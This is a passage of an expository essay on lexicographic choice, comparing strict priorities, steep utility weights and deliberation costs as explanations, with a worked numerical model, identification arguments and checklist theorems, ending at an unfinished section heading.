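# Strict priorities and costly deliberation as rival explanations of lexicographic choice

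## What lexicographic choices are and what could cause them

In lexicographic choice, a person takes whichever option is best on one attribute and looks at a second attribute only to break a tie. The name comes from the dictionary, where the second letter affects the order of only those words that share the first. Economists and psychologists study the pattern partly because it conflicts with the textbook assumption that people will give up some of one thing to get more of another, and partly because the same choices can have very different causes. A person may put the first attribute above everything else, or may care about all the attributes but find it too much trouble to weigh them.

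Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, print a question from a Norwegian survey of people who drive to work. One trip takes 33 minutes and costs €1.80, and the other takes 27 minutes and costs €2.26. Suppose a commuter picks the 27-minute trip and, like 8.3% of the people in that survey, picks the faster trip in every later question too. When two trips take equally long, she picks the cheaper one. She then lets an adviser, such as a travel app, choose for her. The app has the record of her choices and can compare every fare on the network with almost no effort. Should it always choose the faster trip, whatever the fare?

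### The basic terms

An attribute is one respect in which options differ. For the commuter, the attributes are travel time and fare. Killi and colleagues use "lexicographic answering" to mean only the observed pattern, whatever preferences, strategies or coincidences produce it. The term "lexicographic choice" is most useful when it also implies nothing about causes.

A strict priority ordering, by contrast, concerns what the commuter wants. No saving in fare, however large, makes up for any loss of time, however small. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, describe such a preference as stepwise, because the person compares one attribute at a time, and noncompensatory, because an advantage on a lower-ranked attribute never outweighs a disadvantage on a higher-ranked one. They also distinguish it from caring about only one attribute. A commuter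 who cared only about time would be indifferent between two equally fast trips at different fares, whereas a commuter with a strict priority ordering would take the cheaper one. Researchers can tell these two commuters apart only if their survey includes trips that take the same time.

A commuter with a compensatory utility has an exchange rate between time and money, though it may be an extreme one. In the simplest case her utility from a trip is

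*u* = −(*a* × minutes + *b* × fare),

with *a* and *b* both positive, so that *a*/*b* is what a minute is worth to her in euros. She prefers the faster of two trips whenever the extra fare, divided by the minutes saved, comes to less than *a*/*b*. In the Norwegian question the faster trip costs 46 cents more and saves six minutes, a price of €4.60 an hour (leaving aside the traffic information, which also differed between the trips). Anyone who values an hour of travel at more than that should take it.

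Deliberation cost is the time, effort or money that a person spends on finding out or weighing an attribute, measured in units of utility. For the commuter, it is the bother of looking up two fares and deciding whether six minutes are worth the difference. Deliberation is worthwhile only if the value of information, the expected gain in utility from learning something before choosing, exceeds this cost. If checking fares would improve her trips by 5 cents on average and avoiding the bother is worth 20 cents to her, she does better to ignore fares and take the faster trip. Her choices are then called cost-induced lexicographic choices, because they follow the pattern of a strict priority that she does not have.

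### Three explanations for one pattern

The usual list of causes comes from a small experiment on charity. Carlsson and Martinsson (1999), in *Do Hypothetical and Actual Willingness to Pay Differ in Choice Experiments?*, asked 35 economics students in Sweden to choose between packages that combined cash for the student with a donation to an environmental project. One package might hold 35 kronor in cash and 175 for the rainforest, the other 50 in cash and 150 for the Baltic Sea. The students made sixteen hypothetical choices, then sixteen more knowing that the experimenters would draw one and pay it out. Two students never traded cash against donation. One always took the higher cash sum and the other always took the higher donation, even when the money was real.

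Carlsson and Martinsson suggested that such a student might have been simplifying the exercise, might have been shown levels too close together to prompt a trade, or might have had genuinely lexicographic preferences, though they thought such preferences were unlikely to hold over all intervals. Killi and colleagues, who cite the 2001 journal version of the paper, list lexicographic preferences, steep indifference curves and a simplification strategy as possible explanations.

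If the commuter gives arrival time strict priority, she would pay any fare to arrive one second sooner. Goswami and colleagues point out that such preferences look unreasonable mainly because even tiny differences can decide the choice. They add that real menus often contain no tiny differences. Their example is a pair of Samsung phones priced in Canada at about $480 and $600, where the more expensive phone has twice the storage. A buyer who gives price strict priority can choose between them without revealing how she would respond to a one-cent difference. Killi and colleagues discuss a milder version, threshold preferences, in which an attribute has absolute priority up to some level and ordinary trade-offs begin once that level is reached. For example, a commuter might insist on reaching her desk by nine but compare fares freely among the trips that get her there on time.

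Steep weights are a compensatory utility in which the first attribute counts for so much that no trade-off on offer outweighs it. The design of a survey can make choices look lexicographic almost by itself. Killi and colleagues worked with surveys that asked each person about a typical journey and then, by default, set the best and worst levels of each attribute 25% either side of that journey's value. Suppose the commuter's usual trip takes 30 minutes and costs €2. She then sees times of 22.5, 30 and 37.5 minutes and fares of €1.50, €2 and €2.50. A slower trip can save her at most €1 and takes at least 7.5 minutes longer. If an hour is worth more than €8 to her, she never has a reason to choose the slower trip. She will appear to have a strict priority, even though she might have accepted a slower trip to save €5.

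Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) generalise this point in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*. Each question has a boundary price of time, which is the difference in fare divided by the difference in travel time. Choosing the faster trip implies a value of time at or above that boundary, and choosing the cheaper one implies a value at or below it. Someone who switches between the two reveals both a lower and an upper bound, while someone who always takes the faster trip reveals only a lower bound, the highest boundary in the survey. For the commuter that bound is €8 an hour, so her true value could be €9 or €900.

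Both readings assume that she has weighed the fares, or would not change her choices if she did. The simplification account does not assume this. On this view, she values money and time at ordinary rates, but the task is complicated or she is in a hurry, so she bases her choice on one attribute and ignores the rest. She may be following a rule that psychologists call take-the-best, which is to compare the options on each attribute in order of importance and choose by the first one that differs. Her reasons may be harder to defend than a sensible saving of effort. Hess and colleagues mention misunderstanding, boredom and fatigue when discussing respondents who pick the same option throughout a survey.

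They also raise a motive outside the list of three. Some opponents of road tolls refuse every tolled route in a survey, however much time it would save, because they hope to influence policy. This possibility matters more for survey answers than for the choices of a commuter who actually pays her fares.

### Claims about preference and claims about the planner

The explanations differ in kind as well as in content, and the clearest vocabulary for the difference comes from research on machines that infer what people want from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function is a numerical description of what the person wants. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all of the person's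 rationality, biases and limits. A pair of *p* and *R* is compatible with an observed pattern of behavior, or policy, π if *p*(*R*) = π.

Under the strict-priority and steep-weights accounts, the commuter has different tastes but the same planner, which always picks the trip she likes best. (A strict priority may need to be represented by a ranking instead of a single number, but the ranking plays the same role.) Under the simplification account, she has moderate tastes and a planner that stops after the first attribute. All three combinations of tastes and planner yield the same bookings. They are easy to confuse because the same ordering of attributes can describe either her values or her procedure. Goswami and colleagues note that researchers often find the lexicographic rule more useful as a heuristic than as an exact account of how people decide.

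The commuter wants to avoid comparing fares, which is some reason to include that dislike in her reward function. Killi and colleagues observe that a simplified answer misrepresents preferences only under a model that disregards the time people spend on the survey. But the effort of comparing fares comes from working out the choice, not from the trip itself. If the app compares them for her, she still pays the fare and spends time travelling, but she no longer has to deliberate. This gives anyone choosing on her behalf a good reason to include the effort in the model of her planner rather than in the reward function.

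### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Econometrics treats this as a problem of identification. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, starts from everything one could learn from an unlimited amount of a given type of data. Two values of an unknown quantity are observationally equivalent if both are consistent with that knowledge. The quantity is identifiable if no two different values are observationally equivalent, so that the data and the model's assumptions together determine it uniquely. Identification therefore comes before estimation, because a larger sample cannot determine a quantity that is not identifiable. Identification also always depends on a model, since assumptions about how the data arise determine which values remain possible. Lewbel calls a quantity set identified when the data rule out some values but leave a range. The commuter's value of time is set identified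 under the steep-weights account, since the data exclude every value below €8 an hour but none above it.

People often confuse whether more data of the same kind would settle such cases with whether any data on choices could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* makes a similar distinction between transient underdetermination, by the evidence at hand, and permanent underdetermination, by all possible evidence. For example, if someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, the total does not reveal how many oranges they bought. Learning the total again would not help, but an itemized receipt would show the number.

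Strict priority and steep weights can be separated in this way, at least in principle. Questions over a wider range could help, whereas another thousand within the same 25% range would add nothing. Suppose the app offers a trip that takes two minutes longer and costs €50 less. If the commuter accepts, and her choices faithfully carry out her preferences, she has no strict priority on time. If she declines, the lower bound on her value of time rises to €25 a minute, and even steeper weights would still fit her choices. A finite list of choices can therefore refute a strict priority but never establish one, although complete data on every possible pair of trips would decide the question.

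Simplification is harder to isolate. A gap of €50 may be just large enough to make her look at fares, so accepting the slower trip is as consistent with ordinary tastes and a planner that avoids effort as it is with steep weights. Killi and colleagues suggest varying the difficulty of the task instead, such as by showing some people more alternatives than others. If people simplify more when the task is harder, while their preferences stay the same, a rise in lexicographic choice with difficulty would point to simplification. That inference depends on the assumption about how the planner responds to difficulty. The two kinds of test can also interfere with each other, because a wider range of levels may complicate the task and cause some of the simplification it was meant to rule out.

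What choice data can reveal about a planner's rewards depends on what one assumes about the planner. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) assume that the agent always acts optimally, and they distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about its rewards. Representational unidentifiability can't be removed but is harmless, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behavior as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experimental unidentifiability arises because one environment may not reveal enough, and an observer who can choose the environments can remove it in a small number of trials. The commuter's narrow range of fares is an experimental problem if she is assumed to be a perfect maximizer.

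Armstrong and Mindermann add another kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the agent may be less than rational. Observing the agent in more environments may not remove it. They prove that even an observer who knows the agent's whole policy cannot determine the reward function without some assumption about the planner. Their remedy is a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what a person wants or what counts as an error for that person, and which cannot be learned from observing behavior. For the commuter, one such assumption is that she would consider it a mistake to have paid 46 cents for six minutes.

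### What depends on the answer

The direction of the error in survey estimates depends on why people choose lexicographically. Killi and colleagues explain that people who simplify make the analyst overestimate the value of the attribute they focus on, while people whose preferences are too strong for the levels on offer to make them trade may make the analyst underestimate it. Hess and colleagues argue that an analyst using a utility-maximization model should in principle keep respondents who never trade if they have extreme preferences and exclude them if they are using a heuristic, but that it is generally impossible to tell which without further information from the respondents.

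The explanation also affects which trip the app should book. On the question from the Norwegian survey, a commuter with a strict priority wants the 27-minute trip, and so does one with steep weights who values her time above €8 an hour. But if she has been simplifying and values an hour at only €3, the six minutes saved are worth 30 cents to her and cost 46 cents. The app should then book the slower trip, even though her recorded choices all favor the faster one. If a trip one minute faster costs an extra €50, the app should book it for the commuter with a strict priority but not for the simplifier. It should not book it for the commuter with steep weights either, unless her time is worth at least €3,000 an hour.

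Armstrong and Mindermann measure this kind of error by regret, the gap between the best result attainable under the person's true reward function and the result the helper gets. When the commuter chose for herself among similar fares, her rule of thumb could cost her only a few cents a trip. An app that mistakes the rule for a strict priority and applies it to every ticket on the network can cost her far more. The opposite error, treating a true strict priority as a rule of thumb, is no safer, because the commuter then loses something no refund can make good each time the app books her a slower trip. The app could ask her, but someone who has chosen by speed two dozen times in a row may name speed as her reason merely to make sense of those choices. Killi and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the questions they asked people after the choices.

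## A worked example in which both explanations predict the same choices

A model with two options and two attributes can show how a strict priority and a deliberation cost can lead to exactly the same choices. The model is invented, and so are its numbers, which serve only to keep the arithmetic short.

### The set-up

A person chooses between options X and Y. X's advantage over Y is −1, 0 or 1 on attribute 1 and −3, 0 or 3 on attribute 2, where a negative number means that Y is better. She sees the value on attribute 1 at no cost, but learning the value on attribute 2 has a cost *c*. The three values on attribute 2 are equally likely, whatever the value on attribute 1. For the commuter, X and Y could be two trips whose travel times are on the departure board and whose fares take a separate search.

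Suppose that she has a compensatory utility, and that her gain from taking X instead of Y is

3 × (X's advantage on attribute 1) + 2 × (X's advantage on attribute 2).

One step on attribute 1 is then worth one and a half steps on attribute 2. She knows how likely each value of attribute 2 is, and she looks at attribute 2 only when the value of information exceeds *c*.

In *Attributes*, Klabjan, Olszewski and Wolinsky (2010) study nearly the same problem. Their agent decides whether to accept an object whose value is the sum of several attributes. She knows how each attribute varies across such objects but must pay to learn a particular object's attributes. Choosing X over Y amounts to accepting an object whose attributes are X's advantages over Y.

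### When looking is worth the cost

Suppose X is one step better on attribute 1. Without looking at attribute 2, the person takes X, since attribute 2 favors neither option on average. Looking changes her choice only if X turns out to be three steps worse on attribute 2. Her gain from X is then 3 − 6 = −3, so she switches to Y and ends up 3 better off than if she had not looked. This happens with probability 1/3, so the value of information is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The same calculation applies when Y is one step better.

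If the options tie on attribute 1, she has no reason to prefer either before looking at attribute 2. Suppose she would take X. Looking helps her if Y turns out to be three steps better on attribute 2, which is worth 2 × 3 = 6 to her. The probability of this is again 1/3, so the value of information is 6 × 1/3 = 2. This is higher than before because Y's advantage on attribute 2 doesn't have to make up for a disadvantage on attribute 1.

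*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that some decision analysts measure the value of information by the most a person should pay for it, rather than by the expected gain in utility. The two measures agree in this model because she gives up *c* units of utility.

If *c* lies between 1 and 2, she looks at attribute 2 only when attribute 1 ties. If *c* is 1.5, for example, she doesn't look when looking is worth 1 but does when it is worth 2. After looking, she takes whichever option is better on attribute 2. A person with a strict priority on attribute 1 makes the same choices.

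If the cost of looking at attribute 2 is below 1, the compensatory person always looks. She then chooses the option that is worse on attribute 1 whenever it is three steps better on attribute 2, which shows that she makes trade-offs. If the cost is above 2, she never looks, and she chooses blindly when the options tie on attribute 1. Her choices then match those of someone who cares only about attribute 1.

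The same steps work for other numbers. Let the weights on the two attributes be *w*₁ and *w*₂, and let attribute 2 take the values −*r*, 0 and *r*. The value of information is *w*₂*r*/3 on a tie. When attribute 1 differs by one step, it is (*w*₂*r* − *w*₁)/3, or zero if *w*₂*r* is smaller than *w*₁. Costs between these two values produce lexicographic choice. Anyone who cares about both attributes therefore has a range of costs in which she never trades one against the other, and this range is *w*₁/3 wide as long as *w*₂*r* exceeds *w*₁. The result does not depend on the model being this small. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to search for the best strategies in gambles where each piece of information has a price, and in some settings it found take-the-best.

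### Three people who choose alike

Now suppose a person gives attribute 1 a weight of 7 and attribute 2 a weight of 2, and sees both attributes without effort. A difference on attribute 2 can contribute at most 2 × 3 = 6, which is less than the 7 contributed by a one-point difference on attribute 1. So although she weighs both attributes, she always chooses the option that is better on attribute 1 and uses attribute 2 only to break ties.

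Her choices can't be distinguished from those of the strict-priority person or the cost-driven person with *c* between 1 and 2. X and Y can compare in nine ways, and in eight of them all three people make the same choice. In the ninth, the options are equal on both attributes, so the choice reveals nothing. Even a record of what each person looked at might not be enough to tell the three apart, because the strict-priority person needs attribute 2 only when attribute 1 ties, and may also check it only then.

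Both explanations can also be true at once. Someone with weights of 7 and 2 gains nothing from looking at attribute 2 when attribute 1 differs, so she chooses lexicographically at any cost from 0 up to 2. Her weights and her costs would each be enough to explain the pattern, so there is no single answer to which one explains it.

The match depends on attribute 1 moving in whole steps. Suppose X could be better by only a tenth of a step, which is worth 0.3 to the cost-driven person. Switching to Y when Y is three steps better on attribute 2 would gain her 5.7, so looking is worth 1.9. At a cost of 1.5 she would look, and would sometimes choose against attribute 1. In general, she looks whenever the gap on attribute 1 is smaller than 2 − *c* steps, and so treats near ties as ties. The steep-weights person would also give up a tenth of a step, worth 0.7 to her, for three steps on attribute 2.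 Only the strict-priority person would refuse. Menus with very small differences on attribute 1 can therefore show that a person has a compensatory utility, but not whether her earlier choices came from steep weights or from the cost of looking.

### Two interventions that separate them

An observer who can change the situation has better options. One is to display attribute 2 so that considering it takes no effort, which reduces *c* to zero. Another is to change the possible values of attribute 2 from −3, 0, 3 to −4, 0, 4, keeping them equally likely and making sure the person knows about the change. The table shows how each person responds when attribute 1 differs.

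| Person | Attribute 2 displayed free | Attribute 2 widened to −4, 0, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority on attribute 1 | No change | No change |
| Steep weights (7 and 2), no cost | No change, since 6 is less than 7 | Sometimes chooses against attribute 1, since 8 exceeds 7 |
| Weights 3 and 2, *c* = 1.5 | Sometimes chooses against attribute 1, since 6 exceeds 3 | Sometimes chooses against attribute 1, since looking is now worth 5/3 |
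| Weights 3 and 2, *c* = 1.8 | Sometimes chooses against attribute 1, since 6 exceeds 3 | No change, since looking is worth only 5/3 |

Widening the range affects the steep-weights person directly, because four steps on attribute 2 are worth 8 to her. It also gives the cost-driven person more reason to look at attribute 2. When attribute 1 favors X and Y is four steps better on attribute 2, switching gains the cost-driven person 8 − 3 = 5, and a one-in-three chance of gaining 5 is worth 5/3. Klabjan and colleagues prove more generally that if two attributes have the same average but one is more spread out, discovering the more spread-out one is worth at least as much, because more is at stake.

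The free display identifies the cost-driven person whatever her cost was. Widening the range alone gives an ambiguous result. If choices change, the person might have steep weights or a cost of 1.5, and if they do not, she might have a strict priority or a cost of 1.8. A better test therefore displays attribute 2 first, then widens its range while it is still on display. A person who changes her choices only at the second stage has steep weights. One who never changes them has either a strict priority or weights too steep for a range of 4 to overcome, such as 9 and 2.

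Another design varies which attributes people see. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) prove that such data can determine both a person's preferences and how much attention she pays to each attribute. They note that online shops already let customers filter products by attribute. Their result would not settle the present case, because in their model a person attends to each attribute with a fixed probability that does not depend on the other attributes, whereas the cost-driven person attends to attribute 2 exactly when attribute 1 ties. The model also represents preferences as rankings within each attribute, which do not show how much of one attribute would make up for a loss on another.

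*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) estimates how information costs affect real choices, using data on workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. Workers see the pay immediately but need effort to judge how demanding a task would be. At the estimated information costs, the average probability of taking a task is 2.62%, and its elasticity with respect to pay is 0.287. With full information, the probability would be 12.87% and the elasticity 0.037. Wang calculated these figures from a fitted model and did not test them by rewriting the task descriptions, but they suggest that people respond more strongly to an attribute they can see when the others are hard to learn about. An analyst who ignored information costs could mistake part of that response for a preference for pay.

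### What an adviser loses by guessing wrong

Suppose an adviser chooses for the person, as the travel app does for the commuter, and can see both attributes without effort. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) points out that people who find information hard to process may choose differently than they would if fully informed, so their choices are an unreliable guide to their informed preferences. An adviser who doesn't have that difficulty should presumably serve the informed preferences. But all three people have the same record of choices, so the adviser has to guess what those preferences are.

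Suppose the person has weights of 3 and 2 and a cost of 1.5, but the adviser believes she has a strict priority. The adviser goes wrong when one option is a step better on attribute 1 and the other is three steps better on attribute 2. In each case she loses 6 − 3 = 3. If the three values of attribute 1 are also equally likely, these cases make up two in nine choices, and her average loss is 2/3 per choice.

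She still does better than when she chose for herself, because the adviser makes the same choices and spares her the cost of looking, which was 1.5 on every third choice, or 0.5 on average. Her loss is what the adviser could have gained for her but did not, and it grows with the range of options the adviser handles. If attribute 2 could differ by 30 steps instead of 3, each wrong choice would lose her 60 − 3 = 57.

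The adviser makes the opposite mistake by assigning weights of 3 and 2 to a person who has a strict priority. The adviser errs in the same two cases out of nine, this time by giving her the option that is one step worse on attribute 1 and three steps better on attribute 2. The two mistakes are equally frequent, but their severity is much harder to compare.

The cost-driven person's loss of 3 has a clear meaning, because one and a half extra steps on attribute 2 would make up for it. No number of extra steps on attribute 2 would make up for the strict-priority person's lost step on attribute 1. A utility function with weights of 7 and 2 still ranks the original options as she does, and it puts her loss at 7 − 6 = 1. But weights of 700 and 2 give the same ranking and put the loss at 694, and nothing in her preferences favors one number over the other.

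This matters when the adviser balances the two risks. Let *q* be the probability that the person is cost-driven and *L* the number assigned to the strict-priority person's loss. When the attributes conflict, following attribute 1 has an expected loss of 3*q*, and trading the attributes off has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*. If *L* is 1, the adviser should trade them off whenever *q* is above 25%. If *L* is 694, *q* must be above 99.5%. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same difficulty for a learning system that is uncertain between moral theories. Adding up the theories' values, weighted by their probabilities, gives undue influence to any theory whose values are expressed in smaller units, and some pairs of theories may have no common scale.

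An adviser has an easier problem with a steep-weights person. If the adviser wrongly assumes her weights are 3 and 2, she loses 7 − 6 = 1 with each mistake, which half a step on attribute 2 would make up for. If the adviser wrongly assumes she has a strict priority, she loses nothing until the range widens beyond three and a half steps.

### What the interventions take for granted

The free display tests for deliberation cost only if it removes that cost. Putting the fares next to the travel times saves the commuter the search, but she still has to decide what the difference is worth. If the display lowered *c* from 1.8 to 1.2, her choices would not change, because looking would still cost more than the 1 it is worth. Wang needs a similar condition. In that model, tastes and information costs can both be inferred from choices if one observed factor changes payoffs, another changes only the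 cost of information, and that cost comes arbitrarily close to zero for some values of the second factor. Costly information narrows the spread in the pay at which workers would switch to taking a task, because workers who have not learned how the task would suit them respond alike. The full variation in their tastes appears only as the cost approaches zero.

Wang also assumes that neither factor alters the distribution of tastes. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, call a related condition frame separability, meaning that a person's preferences do not depend on how the choice is presented. A display can violate this condition. If prominent fares made the steep-weights person care more about money, raising her weight on attribute 2 from 2 to 2.5, three steps would be worth 7.5 to her, outweighing the 7 from attribute 1. Her choices would then change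 in the same way as those of someone who had been avoiding costly deliberation.

Changing the range can also alter the weights, and experiments disagree about the direction. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, asked people to rank work contracts that combined pay with tasks. They kept two contracts fixed and varied two others to widen the range of either pay or effort. With two attributes, the share preferring the less demanding of the fixed contracts differed by an insignificant 0.9 percentage points between the two cases. When effort had the wide range, that share was 12.9 points higher with four attributes and 9.5 points higher with two attributes under time pressure. In those harder conditions, people apparently gave more weight to whichever attribute varied more. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, found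 the reverse in a laboratory experiment on purchases. Price increases that widened the range of prices led people to buy more, and adding a seemingly irrelevant option raised the amount the average participant would pay by around 17%.

Either effect could mislead an observer who used the table. A 17% rise in willingness to pay corresponds to a fall of about 15% in the weight on price. If widening the range of attribute 2 lowered the steep-weights person's weight on it by that much, from 2 to about 1.7, four steps would be worth about 6.8 to her, which is less than 7. She would not change her choices, and the observer would take her for a strict-priority person. If her weights were instead 9 and 2, and the wider range raised the 2 to 2.5, she would change her choices, although she would not have done so with her original weights.

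Both interventions also assume that a person's errors do not persist through the change. Goldin and Reck infer preferences from people who choose the same option under every presentation, and they acknowledge that this fails if the same bias leads someone to the same mistake each time. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behavior alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how it plans allows for errors of any kind, but an ordinary habit is enough to cause the problem here. A person with weights of 3 and 2 might habitually stop at attribute 1 whenever it differs, even when attribute 2 is on display and even when it ranges from −4 to 4. Her row in the table would show "No change" twice, like the strict-priority person's, and an adviser who relied on it would keep giving her advice that lost her 3 or more in value each time the attributes conflicted.

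## Lexicographic procedures that maximize an ordinary utility function

The habitual person with weights of 3 and 2 lost value because she stopped at the first attribute that differed, but stopping there does not always lose value. To find the longer of two recordings, for example, most people compare the hours, then the minutes if the hours tie, then the seconds. This procedure is lexicographic, yet it always picks the recording with more seconds in total, and every second counts equally towards that total. It works because the minutes and seconds can add at most 59 minutes and 59 seconds, which is less than an hour.

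### When a weighted sum reproduces a lexicographic rule

Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, derived the necessary and sufficient conditions for a linear utility function, a weighted sum of the attributes, to represent a lexicographic rule over attributes with discrete levels. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, states that the condition for yes-or-no attributes is that each weight must be larger than the sum of all the weights after it.

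Suppose the commuter gives a trip 4 points if it is direct, 2 if it has a guaranteed seat and 1 if it has Wi-Fi. A direct trip with neither of the other features scores 4, and an indirect trip with both scores 3. The eight possible trips score from 0 to 7 with no ties, and ranking them by score gives the same order as a strict priority on directness, then seats, then Wi-Fi. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 would not give this order, because the first two trips would tie at 3. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the indirect trip would score higher, by 5 to 4.

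The scores 0 to 7 are the binary numbers 000 to 111, and numbers of equal length are ordered like words, by the first digit that differs. *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* (Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli, 2019) explains that, for attributes with more than two levels, Kohli and Jedidi used a number system whose base changes from one digit to the next. Clock time is such a system. In general, the smallest step on an attribute must add more to the score than all the later attributes combined could.

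This makes strict priority and steep weights harder to tell apart than a narrow survey does. Even the commuter's choices from all 28 pairs of the eight trips would fit both accounts, because both rank these trips identically. The rankings can differ only if the options change. If some tickets were refundable and she gave that 2 points, an indirect trip with all three extras would score 5 and beat a direct trip with none.

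In data on personal computers, Kohli and Jedidi found that two-thirds of their subjects used some kind of lexicographic rule and one in five used the standard one. A weighted sum can represent the standard rule when attributes are discrete, so these figures describe a pattern of choice without identifying its cause.

People whose weights fail the condition will often still choose as if their weights met it. Şimşek fitted linear rules to 51 datasets from fields including medicine, sport and ecology, to predict which of two objects would score higher on some outcome. When every attribute was reduced to two levels, on average only 17% of a dataset's fitted rules had weights steep enough to guarantee agreement with a lexicographic rule. But deciding by the first attribute that differed gave the same answer as the full linear rule for a median of 96% of pairs, and 85% of pairs with the original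 numerical attributes. Deciding this way reduced accuracy by a median of 0% in the two-level data and 4% in the numerical data.

The agreement is so high because attributes seldom conflict enough to matter. Şimşek illustrates this with two piles of coins, one with 6 one-dollar, 4 fifty-cent and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other with 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but the first is ahead on every running count (6 to 3, 10 to 8, 12 to 9), so it would be worth more under any coin values that decline in that order. On average, 87% of pairs in the two-level data had this structure or were tied on every attribute. Such high agreement is less likely in travel surveys, where questions like the Norwegian one deliberately set a faster trip against a cheaper one.

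### Why the representation fails for continuous attributes

If travel time can vary continuously, no weight on it is large enough to give it strict priority. The steep-weights person already chose against attribute 1 when the difference on it was small enough, and raising her weight from 7 to 700 would only make this happen at smaller differences.

A more complicated formula does not help either. Suppose a utility function gave time strict priority over fare, with both continuous. For each travel time, it would have to assign a higher number to a €1 trip than to a €2 trip, and the numbers between those two would form an interval. Any faster trip would need a number above the whole interval and any slower trip a number below it, so the intervals for different travel times could not overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so every travel time would have its own fraction. But a continuous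 scale has more points than there are fractions, so no such function exists. Economists have known this at least since a 1954 paper by Gérard Debreu.

Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) show in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* that a utility function can represent lexicographic preferences if and only if every attribute except the least important has countably many levels, which rules out continuous scales. Each level of a more important attribute needs a gap above it to fit the less important attributes, and a continuous scale leaves no gaps. If timetables list whole minutes, the function −minutes + 1/(1 + fare) gives time strict priority over a continuous fare, because the fare term never exceeds 1. For example, a 27-minute trip costing €9 scores −26.9, which is higher than the −27 for a free 28-minute trip.

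### Choosing by checklist

Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, prove a much more general result about sequential procedures. A property is any set of options, such as all sports cars, and a checklist is an ordered list of properties. A buyer on a used-car lot takes the first property and eliminates every car that lacks it, unless they all do. She then applies the next property to the cars that remain. The list may be infinite, but for any menu the eliminations must end after finitely many steps. The method seems to rule out trade-offs, since no later property can bring back a car that an earlier one removed.

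Yet anyone who chooses by checklist maximizes a utility function, and it can be read off the list. Suppose the commuter asks whether a trip takes at most 30 minutes, costs at most €2, takes at most 25 minutes and costs at most €1.50, in that order. A 29-minute trip at €1.90 has the first two properties only. Writing 1 for each property it has and 0 for each it lacks gives 1100, and as binary places after the point these digits make 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. A 24-minute trip at €2.20 gives 1010, or 0.625. She takes the slower trip, giving up five minutes to save 30 cents. (The general proof uses powers of three instead of two, because some numbers can be written in two ways in binary.)

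The converse holds for anyone who maximizes a utility function and chooses from finite menus. Their checklist contains the property "has a utility of at least *r*" for every fraction *r*. The best option on a menu survives every step, and each worse option is eliminated by the time the list reaches a fraction between its utility and the best option's. Mandler and colleagues call the two models nearly equivalent because the equivalence can fail for infinite menus. Someone who wants the largest number in a continuous range may get ever closer to it without finishing. If a checklist only has to approach the right choice, the equivalence is exact.

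A few properties can distinguish many levels of preference. Each property divides the options into those that have it and those that lack it, so *k* properties produce up to 2 to the power *k* patterns. Twenty properties produce up to 1,048,576 patterns, enough to distinguish a million levels of preference, whereas asking "Is it the best? Is it the second best?" and so on could take 999,999 questions. Eight options ranked from 1 (worst) to 8 (best) need only three properties: {8, 7, 6, 5}, {8, 7, 4, 3} and {8, 6, 4, 2}. Two properties would leave some options with identical patterns. In the commuter's eight trips, the three sets are the direct trips, those with a seat and those with Wi-Fi.

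This count ignores how much effort each step takes. The properties in the converse proof refer to utility itself, so someone who has not yet worked out what six minutes are worth to her cannot apply them. Mandler and colleagues also note that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use. Their example is a medical rule that withholds an antibiotic from children with pneumonia if the fever has lasted less than two days or the child is under three. The rule's three simple steps could be merged into one property, but that property would group cases that have little in common.

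### What the procedure leaves open

When time and fare are both continuous, a checklist user cannot have a strict priority on time, because no utility function represents that preference. To rank trips exactly by time, she would need infinitely many cut-offs for time, so she would never get to fare. A real checklist uses a few cut-offs and treats the trips between them as equal, which allows trade-offs between time and fare. A single property can also contain a trade-off. Mandler and colleagues' example is a limit of 800 calories on a meal of meat and potatoes, where more of one leaves room for less of the other.

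So we can infer little about what the commuter values from the fact that she checks time before fare. She might have a strict priority over whole minutes, or her cut-offs might implement an exchange rate between minutes and euros. The theorem also doesn't imply that she would endorse the utility function inferred from her choices. The habitual person's choices maximize a function with weights of 7 and 2, but those weights are not her own.

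The theorem doesn't cover some shortcuts, because a checklist has to stay the same from one menu to the next. Suppose the commuter values an hour at €6 and compares fares only when two trips differ by less than five minutes. Offered 24 minutes at €3.00 or 28 minutes at €2.50, she takes the slower trip, because it saves her 50 cents and the extra four minutes are worth only 40 cents to her. For the same reason, she prefers 32 minutes at €2.00 to the 28-minute trip. But between 24 and 32 minutes, she ignores the fares and takes the faster trip. Her choices go in a circle, which no utility function or strict priority allows. If her tastes are stable and she isn't choosing at random, a circle like this is evidence of a shortcut.

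### Take-the-best as a limit of Bayesian inference

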